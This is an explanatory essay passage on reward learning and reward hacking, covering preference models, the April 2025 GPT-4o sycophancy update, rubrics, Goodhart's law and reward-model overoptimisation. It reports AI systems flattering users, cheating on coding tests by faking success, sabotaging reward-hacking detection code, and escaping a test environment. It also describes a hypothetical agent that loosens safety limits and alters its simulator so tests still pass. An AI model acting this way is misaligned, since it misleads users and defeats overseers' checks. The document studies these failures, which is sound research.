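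| Reward model | Jailbreaks where the harmful reply scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters on which reply was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, using the low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end of the range roughly halved the jailbreak rate and lowered agreement on helpfulness by two percentage points. These are small experiments from 2023, and the percentages don't apply to current chatbots.

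A designer who knows which question each rater answered can avoid the problem by training a separate model for each question and weighting the models' scores openly. Large developers have since moved towards training with several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes signals including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, and notes that their relative weights affect the result.

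### Telling goals from mistakes

A system could also use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from what they do, without asking them anything. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. The paper models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is the process, biases included, that turns goals into actions. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

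Take a chess player who usually plays well but sometimes loses her queen through carelessness. Each of these explanations predicts every move she makes:

| What she wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| To lose | By picking moves that work against her goal, with some mistakes |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly |

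Watching more games doesn't help distinguish the four explanations, because they predict the same move in every possible position. Scientists often choose the simplest explanation in such cases. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. In any reasonable programming language, the second explanation is about as short as the first, because it adds only two minus signs. The third and fourth are close to the shortest possible, because they need little beyond the moves.

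The sensible explanation also has to specify which moves were mistakes, and the researchers conjecture that this makes it longer. They argue that human biases are complicated, and that people from different cultures, or even one person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as irrational.

Anyone watching a chess player would assume that she wants to win. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions about each other that they can't have learned from observation alone. The two researchers see "no reason for despair", because a system with a few such assumptions might be able to infer the rest.

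The Bradley–Terry formula already assumes that a rater picks the better reply more often than not, which rules out the player who wants to lose. But this assumption fails when most raters make the same mistake. If 60% of them choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, the wrong answer gets a score about 0.41 higher. Adding more raters of the same kind would make that figure more precise without correcting the error.

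Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose assuming resource rationality, meaning that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. A system could then infer a goal from a failed plan and give a hasty choice less weight than a considered one. Mindermann and Armstrong had discussed related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to put into practice. They also objected that such theories assume human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. This is a good objection to theories that explain biases by our evolutionary past, but it has less force against a model of a chess player who is short of time.

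### What people are judging when they choose

In robotics and games, raters often compare short clips of behaviour, called segments. Designers usually assume that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When chance plays no part, the regret of a segment is

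V(start) − [rewards during the segment + V(end)],

where V is the highest total reward the agent can still get from that point on.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and an agent starts five steps from its goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away each have a total reward of −2, so a model based on total reward predicts that raters will be evenly split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the steps towards the goal and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the steps away. Putting these values into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98% chance that a rater picks the steps towards the goal.

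The researchers tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared routes for a delivery van on a small grid. They first learned how much money each event earned or cost, so the true reward was known. The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the choice people made a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the total reward model.

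Regret therefore describes the choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. When the researchers trained reward functions on these choices, both models led to nearly optimal driving with enough data, but the regret model did so more often with little data. The experiment covered one simple task and measured how people apply a reward they have been taught, which may differ from how they judge things they care about.

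The choice of model also affects what the scores mean. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a designer assumes that people's choices reflect total reward when they are actually based on regret. In the example, the learned score would be 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away. These scores measure how good each decision was. An agent that maximised their sum would still go to the goal.

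But comparing segments of equal length can't show whether every score is too high by the same amount. Such an error can change what the agent should do. For the robot described earlier, adding 2 to every reward made idling better than finishing the job. Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in their own experiments, in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal.

People who give rewards directly, instead of comparing segments, may not be scoring behaviour at all. In 2019, Mark Ho, Fiery Cushman and colleagues reported experiments in which people taught a learner with rewards and punishments, using them mainly to communicate which behaviour they wanted. For example, a teacher who praises each step towards a door expects the learner to understand that the door is the goal. But a learner that maximises praise may get more of it by stepping back and forth, as the simulated bicycle did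 by riding in circles. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the praise as a measure of value, even though it is a sensible way to communicate the goal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

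OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 3 points higher on thumbs. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and thumbs a weight of 0.1, the flattering reply scores 0.6 lower overall. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, it scores 0.2 higher, even though no rater has changed their mind about either reply.

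OpenAI's checks before the release failed in a similar way. The new version did well on the standard tests, but none of them tested for flattery, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and several things changed at once, so the case is only moderate evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. It is stronger evidence that people's approval of single replies can differ from what is good for them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user who presses thumbs-up after being told that a risky plan is brilliant hasn't yet seen how the plan turns out.

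A user can enjoy a flattering reply and still want an assistant that warns them about a bad plan, but a button under each reply records only the enjoyment. If some users do want flattery, OpenAI may have replaced their values with its own when it overruled the preference they expressed. OpenAI partly accepted this point, saying that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users and that it would offer more choice.

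OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let testers' judgement block a release even when the measurements looked good.

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, however well they are measured. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a list of their choices leaves out why they made them. If someone picks a train over a flight, the reason could be price, comfort or the climate, and their choice on the next trip would depend on which it was. A reward function also assumes that every pair of options can be ranked, which Ruth Chang's cases of parity call into question.

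Preferences also change. A system could aim for what a person would want if they were better informed, which helps when the person lacks a fact. But preferences can change because someone takes up a new way of life or gets used to bad conditions, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are clearly better informed. If the system instead serves whatever a person prefers at the moment, it may be able to score well by changing what they prefer.

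Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose standards suited to the system's role. A general assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant, which respects the user's values even when a request conflicts with them, doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard personal choice, and refuses to harm others. The people affected would have to agree on these standards.

They accept that reward learning suits narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They also point out that much RLHF already works the way they recommend, because companies usually ask raters which reply is more helpful or less harmful rather than which one they personally prefer. On this view, the comparisons are evidence about a standard, and "preference" is a misleading name for them.

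The best argument for comparisons is that people can recognise good behaviour they can't describe. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. In 2022, OpenAI reported that raters preferred replies from a model trained partly on comparisons over replies from the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Those systems are long out of date, but comparisons remain useful wherever nobody can write down exactly what makes a reply good.

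Moving from preferences to standards also leaves disagreement unresolved. If raters disagree about which reply is more helpful, a reward model combines their judgements by Borda count, just as it combines their tastes. Someone still has to decide what a good assistant does, and a standard set by a company may be further from a user's values than the user's own choices are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the better account of the GPT-4o case, because a standard for good assistants explains what was wrong with replies that users liked. But for a film recommendation or the tone of a letter, the user's preference is usually the only standard.

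### Written principles and rubrics

Designers can also write the standard down and have a language model apply it. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two replies according to a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful one. Designers train a reward model on these comparisons. Anthropic found that the resulting chatbots were less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than ones trained on human judgements of harm. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

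*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3 a user's description or examples of the desired behavior and used its yes-or-no outputs as the reward. In one task, an agent had to reject offers of money that the user would consider unfair. One example with a short explanation was enough for accurate outputs, but accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points without the explanation. This supports the point that reasons carry information that choices leave out. Across three kinds of simple game, agents trained this way were on average 35% more accurate than agents trained by the comparison methods. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and language models have since come into routine use for judging outputs in training.

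A more detailed version is the rubric, a list of criteria for one question, each worth a number of points. OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations released in 2025, comes with more than 48,000 criteria written by 262 doctors. The same year, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics as rewards, with a language model checking each criterion. This raised scores on HealthBench by up to about 30% compared with training on a single overall rating from a language model. Because HealthBench also uses rubrics, the result shows that models can learn to meet this kind of criterion, but not that patients would be better off.

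Unlike comparisons, rubrics can represent what is at stake. The designer of the college chatbot could give 10 points for mentioning the Pell Grant to a student who might qualify, however few such students there are. But points also create trade-offs, as the rewards for driving did. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 for each of four useful explanations. A reply that gives all four explanations but doesn't mention an ambulance scores 12, while a reply that only says to call one scores 10.

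By 2026, written principles were central to how some companies trained their models. In January, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that explains the reasons behind its principles, and said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of replies. But writing down a principle doesn't ensure that the reward reflects it. For example, OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged flattery when the company released the GPT-4o update.

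A rubric also contains only the criteria its writers thought of. When the business students listed their objectives, they missed about half of those that mattered to them. The testers who found GPT-4o slightly off had no criterion for what was wrong, and a rubric written that week might not have had one either. This is a good reason to keep asking people for overall judgements alongside any rubric, and to add a criterion when those judgements disagree with the rubric's scores.

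## What happens when an almost correct objective is optimised hard?

A school has ten hours a week to divide between reading and music. The head teacher values x hours of reading and y hours of music at √x + √y, so each extra hour of a subject adds less value than the one before. She buys timetable software whose objective counts only the hours of reading.

| Hours of reading (the proxy) | Hours of music | True value |
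|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the school starts with two hours of reading, moving the first three hours from music to reading improves the timetable. Each further hour makes it worse, and beyond eight hours of reading the school would have been better off without the software. The last hour does the most damage, because it adds 0.16 in reading and removes 1 in music. Software that could make only small changes might have stopped at five or six hours, and the head would have had no reason to doubt the objective.

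This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The popular form of the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Missing attributes and wrong weights

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, generalise the timetable example. Their model has a person, a robot and a list of attributes that the person cares about, and it makes these assumptions:

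- the person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute;
- resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them;
- each attribute has a lowest possible level;
- the robot's proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one;
- the robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

If the robot's changes settle to a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its lowest level. If one were still higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

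Leaving music out of the objective isn't always harmful. If the head valued the timetable at 2x + y, ten hours of reading would be the best choice. Even in the original example, the loss is limited because music can't fall below zero hours.

The loss has no limit when an omitted attribute can keep falling and each further drop matters more. Suppose y is a bank balance that can go into debt, x + y is still 10, and the person's utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ. An even split gives a utility of about −0.01, a balance of 0 gives about −1, and a debt of 5 gives about −148. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their exact condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction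 leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad. Diminishing returns in every attribute guarantee this if utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resources needed for a further unit never shrink towards zero.

Their main illustration is a content recommendation system. It has four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being), whose squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is the sum of the four attributes. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. The best mix is 5 of each, which gives 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, for a utility of 14.1.

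Including every attribute in the proxy may not prevent this. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that the philosopher Sven Neth found the 2021 model insightful but too narrow in the proxies it considers, because a proxy can include every attribute and still be simpler than the person's real values. The paper therefore studies proxies that rise with every attribute but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth also sees harmful proxy maximisation as a problem for applying decision theory generally.

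For the school, x + 0.9y is such a proxy. It counts an hour of music as 90% of an hour of reading, but the software assigns all ten hours to reading, and true value falls to 3.16. The proxy 3√x + √y has much worse weights, since it triples the value of reading, but with it the software assigns nine hours to reading and one to music, for a true value of 4.00. In this example, ignoring diminishing returns does more damage than getting the weights wrong.

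Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy of this kind always leads to a state where no attribute can rise without another falling. But at least one such proxy leads to the worst of those states. In their restaurant example, an agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

They also show that a proxy can be right almost everywhere and still be disastrous. At a railway junction with four possible switch settings, a proxy might score three correctly and give the highest score to the fourth, which causes a crash. They acknowledge that proving such a proxy exists doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. That probability would depend on which errors training tends to make, which their model doesn't cover.

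In the Hungry Thirsty game, a small reward for an intermediate situation meant that the agent's best strategy was to stay at the water forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that this can happen even when the final goal has a far larger reward. Suppose a laboratory robot gets 1,000 points for each experiment but needs 10,000 steps to prepare the next. Experiments then earn it only about 0.1 points per step, so if it also got 50 points per step for holding the equipment, it would do no experiments.

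### What counts as reward hacking

Researchers disagree about when a gap between a proxy and the true objective counts as reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

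Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

This depends on the robot having only eight possible policies, one for each set of rooms. If policies can include chance, almost no proxy is safe in this sense. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree that the best policy is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0, while a third policy has a true value of 6 and a proxy value of 5. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.55 and the worst otherwise gets 5.5 on both scales. This mixture ranks above the third policy under the proxy but below it under the true reward. A similar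 mixture produces a reversal for any policy whose value differs between the two scales, so a safe proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that randomise separately in each state. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy does exist if the policies differ in more than one direction when each is represented by how often it takes each action in each state. This condition comes from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which corrects the original one.

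The definition is deliberately strict. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if solving climate change would leave the dishes dirty, even though nobody expects the robot to discover how to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan consider the definition too restrictive. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward when the system behaves in some ordinary reference way. Hacking occurs if optimising that proxy reduces the true reward below its level under the reference behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that score highly on the proxy but are worse by the true objective.

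In the timetable example, the school's proxy is hackable before anyone runs the software. Under the survey's definition, hacking begins after five hours of reading, when true value starts to fall. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, it begins after eight hours, when the timetable becomes worse than the one the school started with. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is the most useful for deciding whether to use a system at all, and the survey's is better for deciding when to stop training it.

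### The curve for reward models

Reward models learned from human comparisons are also proxies. The true reward is what people want, which is expensive to measure thousands of times. To measure the effects of optimising these proxies, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labelled by the gold-standard model, then optimised language models against the proxies.

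They measured optimisation by KL divergence, which is 0 when a model's probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move away from the original ones. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 3 and β is 1, for example, the gain peaks at about 7.4 when the KL divergence is about 55. It is back to zero at a divergence of about 403. Whatever the values of α and β, the whole gain disappears at about 2.7 times the value of d at which it peaks.

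Selection causes part of the gap between the two scores. A proxy score is true quality plus an error, and the highest-scoring reply out of thousands probably has an error in its favour. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a reply that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. A higher score still means a better reply on average. Quality falls only if the errors become larger or more one-sided as replies become less like the training data. The 2026 survey explains the fall this way, with superficial features coming to dominate the score.

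The models in these experiments are now old, but the curve has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted direct alignment algorithms well, even though these train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements took the place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of replies, a common superficial feature, didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

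Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far optimisation should go for a given amount of data. In their model, the true quality of replies is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the KL divergence is at most K, the gain is at most roughly

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM)),

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given question. Optimising beyond a divergence of log(pM) therefore can't add to the ceiling and risks over-optimisation.

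More data raises the limit on the gain very slowly. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of about 3.4 standard deviations, and 300 million allow about 5.0. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted shape with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. As in the 2022 study, the gold standard was a model, so people's errors in judging replies could add problems that neither experiment measured.

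### How many bits does a safe objective need?

A falling score is much less serious than a catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy try to connect the two for objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes. They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines.

The first baseline is the best value an agent can achieve when its policy contains no information about its surroundings or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second baseline is the best average value from a highly capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be much lower than the first, because such an agent might completely rearrange the world in pursuit of an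 arbitrary goal. They choose a threshold between the two baselines and call any performance below it catastrophic.

Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold. With information in bits, it is

(1/a) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))].

The threshold is t, and b is the lower baseline plus half its standard deviation. For any particular outcome, there is some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The attainability, a, is the highest of these average chances across all outcomes.

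A proxy needs far more information when its designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If the possible outcomes are divided into a million boxes, and the designer doesn't know which one box will hold the attainable outcomes, the proxy must pick out a good outcome in every box. That takes a million times as much information as doing so for one box.

Putting numbers into the formula gives less alarming results than the paper's conclusion would suggest. All the rows below use a threshold of 0.5.

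| Baseline b | Attainability a | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 4.7 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits, or 291 kilobytes |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9.0 million bits, or 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |

The objective in the second row is smaller than many photographs. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a 300-kilobyte objective wouldn't necessarily be safe. But with these inputs, the theorem doesn't make a safe objective unattainable. If each human comparison supplies at most one bit, 2.3 million comparisons could in principle be enough.

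Marklund and colleagues get a much larger figure from the example of a coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome, a full record of everything the agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. For the bracketed part of the formula to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Good outcomes might be that rare among all possible records, because nearly every possible terabyte of data is meaningless noise. But a designer can rule out the noise with a short description, without listing each bad record.

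The theorem doesn't allow for such descriptions, because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. If they are, you can't infer anything from one outcome being good about the value of any other, even one that differs by a single character in a log file. The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of what the agent can achieve.

The paper relaxes the first assumption by grouping outcomes into cells of equal value. It argues that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable, so a whole cell may be no more attainable than one outcome in it. This seems wrong for the cells that matter most. An agent that runs an electricity grid could almost never make a year's demand follow one exact curve, but it could very often reach some version of a normal year. If it could reach a normal year half the time, and no cell were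 more attainable, the minimum would be the 4.7 bits in the first row.

The theorem is still useful because it shows what the argument for catastrophe depends on. If an agent's options are so unfamiliar that human descriptions don't group them correctly, the independence assumption becomes more realistic and the required information grows. The required information may be small, however, if people's concepts carry over to new situations.

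### Stopping before the maximum

The same paper proves a more hopeful result. Suppose an agent starts from a harmless, uninformed policy and maximises λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from that policy. A larger λ means harder optimisation. For any positive amount of information, some proxy and some value of λ give a better result than the uninformed policy, provided some uninformed policies have a chance of being better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. The law doesn't specify which λ to use, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny.

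A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation by using the proxy to rank the actions that a trusted source might take, then picking at random from the top share, such as the top 1%. Suppose one in 100,000 of the trusted source's actions is disastrous. A maximiser will pick a disastrous action every time if the proxy rates it highest, whereas a quantilizer that uses the top 1% will pick one at most once in 1,000 choices. But the protection weakens over many decisions, since 1,000 independent choices at that rate give a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

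A limit on KL divergence offers less protection against a single rare action. Making a one-in-a-million action certain adds only log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, to the divergence. In the numerical example for the 2022 curve, the gain didn't peak until the divergence reached 55. A language model could therefore stay well within a sensible limit on average and still take one action that its original version would almost never have taken.

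Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change any omitted attribute, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. But this requires the robot to protect things that nobody has listed, and researchers don't yet know how to make a robot do that reliably.

The other remedy is to update the objective often. This can still fail if the robot destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react. But if the robot never wastes resources, the person can safely reward whichever attribute currently gives the most value for the resources it uses, then change the objective as conditions change. The head of the school could reward reading until it reached five hours, then stop rewarding it. This works only if the person can respond faster than the robot changes the world and the robot doesn't interfere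 with changes to the objective.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. Part of its argument assumes that capable agents with many different goals would all seek resources and influence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that some misalignment would be unsurprising, but objects to arguments of this type on the grounds that catastrophe requires a much stronger kind. The objection is fair, because the omitted-attribute theorem shows only that a small omission can cause a large loss when optimisation is complete and the omitted attribute can fall a long way. It doesn't show that a real system will meet both conditions.

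### Reward hacking in current systems

Early cases of reward hacking were mostly harmless. In 2016, OpenAI described a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the course. In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to hacking in five. In some cases the true reward rose along with the imperfect one and then suddenly collapsed.

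In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Its researchers gave a language model information on how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a test program exit early with a signal that meant success.

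Learning to cheat also led the model to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Standard safety training based on conversations improved the model's behaviour in conversations but left problems in tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

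The study shows that a flaw in the reward for one task can have effects beyond that task, which neither the timetable nor the attribute model would predict. It can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose vulnerable tasks.

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, but counting it as success credits the model with work that nobody wanted.

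Designers can usually patch a flaw once they have found it. Marklund and colleagues agree that no particular bad outcome is inevitable, but they doubt that anyone can list all the possible ones in advance. Suppose an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. It could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both, but only after thinking of them. Patching works well when someone can notice the failure and reverse it, as with a term of lost music lessons, but it comes too late if the first failure is a blackout.

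The 2022 experiments give only limited support to those who reply that regularisation, a penalty or limit that keeps a model close to its original version, is enough. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, so in that setting it was no better than stopping early. Stopping early helps if the designer can tell when true value has started to fall. The experimenters could tell because they had the gold model, but a developer has only samples of human judgement, and those samples looked good before the GPT-4o update.

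Most past cases of reward hacking were harmless, which is reassuring about systems that played games or wrote short replies. It is weaker evidence about systems that act on real computers, because the damage from a reward hack depends on what the system can reach. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents that had left their test environment and attacked an outside company seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. The harm was real but limited, and the agents' apparent aim fits the theory of reward hacking better than a wish to do damage would.

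Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and checking the policy separately before deploying it. That is sound advice, but the check must use something the training did not optimise. If developers keep adjusting a system until it passes the same test, the test becomes another proxy.

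## Why does the definition of an optimal agent need a utility function?

A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher, so "optimal" has no meaning until someone chooses what to score. Suppose the can-collecting robot receives a reward of 0 whatever it does. Searching until the battery dies, recharging first and driving into a wall all have a return of 0, so all three are optimal. Now suppose the robot receives 1 for each step on which it drives into the wall and 0 otherwise. Driving into the wall is then optimal. A designer can make any policy optimal by giving a reward of 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other.

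Some researchers have tried to define the best possible agent for every environment at once. The best-known of these definitions still depends on a particular objective, because its formula includes reward.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

In 2000, Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent meant to act well in an environment it knows nothing about beforehand. It is a mathematical ideal, because no computer could carry out the full calculation. At step k, AIXI compares every policy π it could follow until a final step m, and gives each one the value

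value(π) = Σ 2^(−|q|) × [rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ],

where the sum runs over programs q. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest value. The formula has these parts:

- Each q is a candidate environment, written as a computer program that takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards. Only programs that match everything that has happened so far stay in the sum.
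- The weight 2^(−|q|) depends on the program's length in bits, |q|. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments count for more.
- The bracket contains the rewards that the policy would collect if q were the true environment.
- The maximisation picks the policy for which the weighted total is highest.

Reward appears in the bracket as the quantity to maximise. Every program also outputs rewards, so past rewards help to rule out candidate programs.

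Suppose that only two programs remain, with lengths of 3 and 5 bits, and that AIXI has one step left. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Under the shorter program, going left gives a reward of 0.5 and going right gives 0. Under the longer one, left gives 0 and right gives 1. The weighted reward is 0.5/8, or about 0.063, for left and 1/32, or about 0.031, for right, so AIXI goes left. If the shorter program gave a reward of only 0.2 for left, with its length unchanged, the weighted reward for left would be 0.025 and AIXI would go right.

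Shane Legg and Hutter developed a measure of machine intelligence from AIXI in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give a policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(ν, π).

The sum runs over all computable environments ν. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that produces ν, and V(ν, π) is the expected discounted reward of π in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Reward enters the formula only through V. The formula scores any policy, so it contains no maximisation. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest score.

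The goals are part of the environments. A maze with a reward at the left exit and the same maze with the reward at the right exit count as two environments. If they are equally simple, a policy has no overall advantage from always turning left, and it scores well by finding out where the reward is.

The measure still assumes that an intelligent agent pursues reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a very low score is just as hard to achieve as a very high one. An agent that maximises 1 − r instead of the reward r must predict its environment just as well to avoid reward, yet it gets the lowest possible score. An agent that skilfully pursued something unrelated to the reward could also look unintelligent by this measure.

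### How much depends on the prior

The reward alone doesn't determine what AIXI does, because the weight AIXI gives each environment depends on the programming language used to describe it. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe in one language might take 300 in another. Theorists represent the choice of language as a choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

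When a predictor is learning a computable sequence, changing the choice of universal machine adds at most a fixed number to the bound on its errors, however long the sequence is. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the right answer at every step, whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never find out that its prior was wrong.

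The first example is an agent that lives for m steps and has two possible actions, left and right. It uses a machine constructed to read the first m digits of each program as instructions to keep or swap the agent's actions. For every program in which left leads to a reward, another of equal length has right lead to the same reward. The two cancel out, so the agent's expected reward is the same whatever it does, and every policy is optimal.

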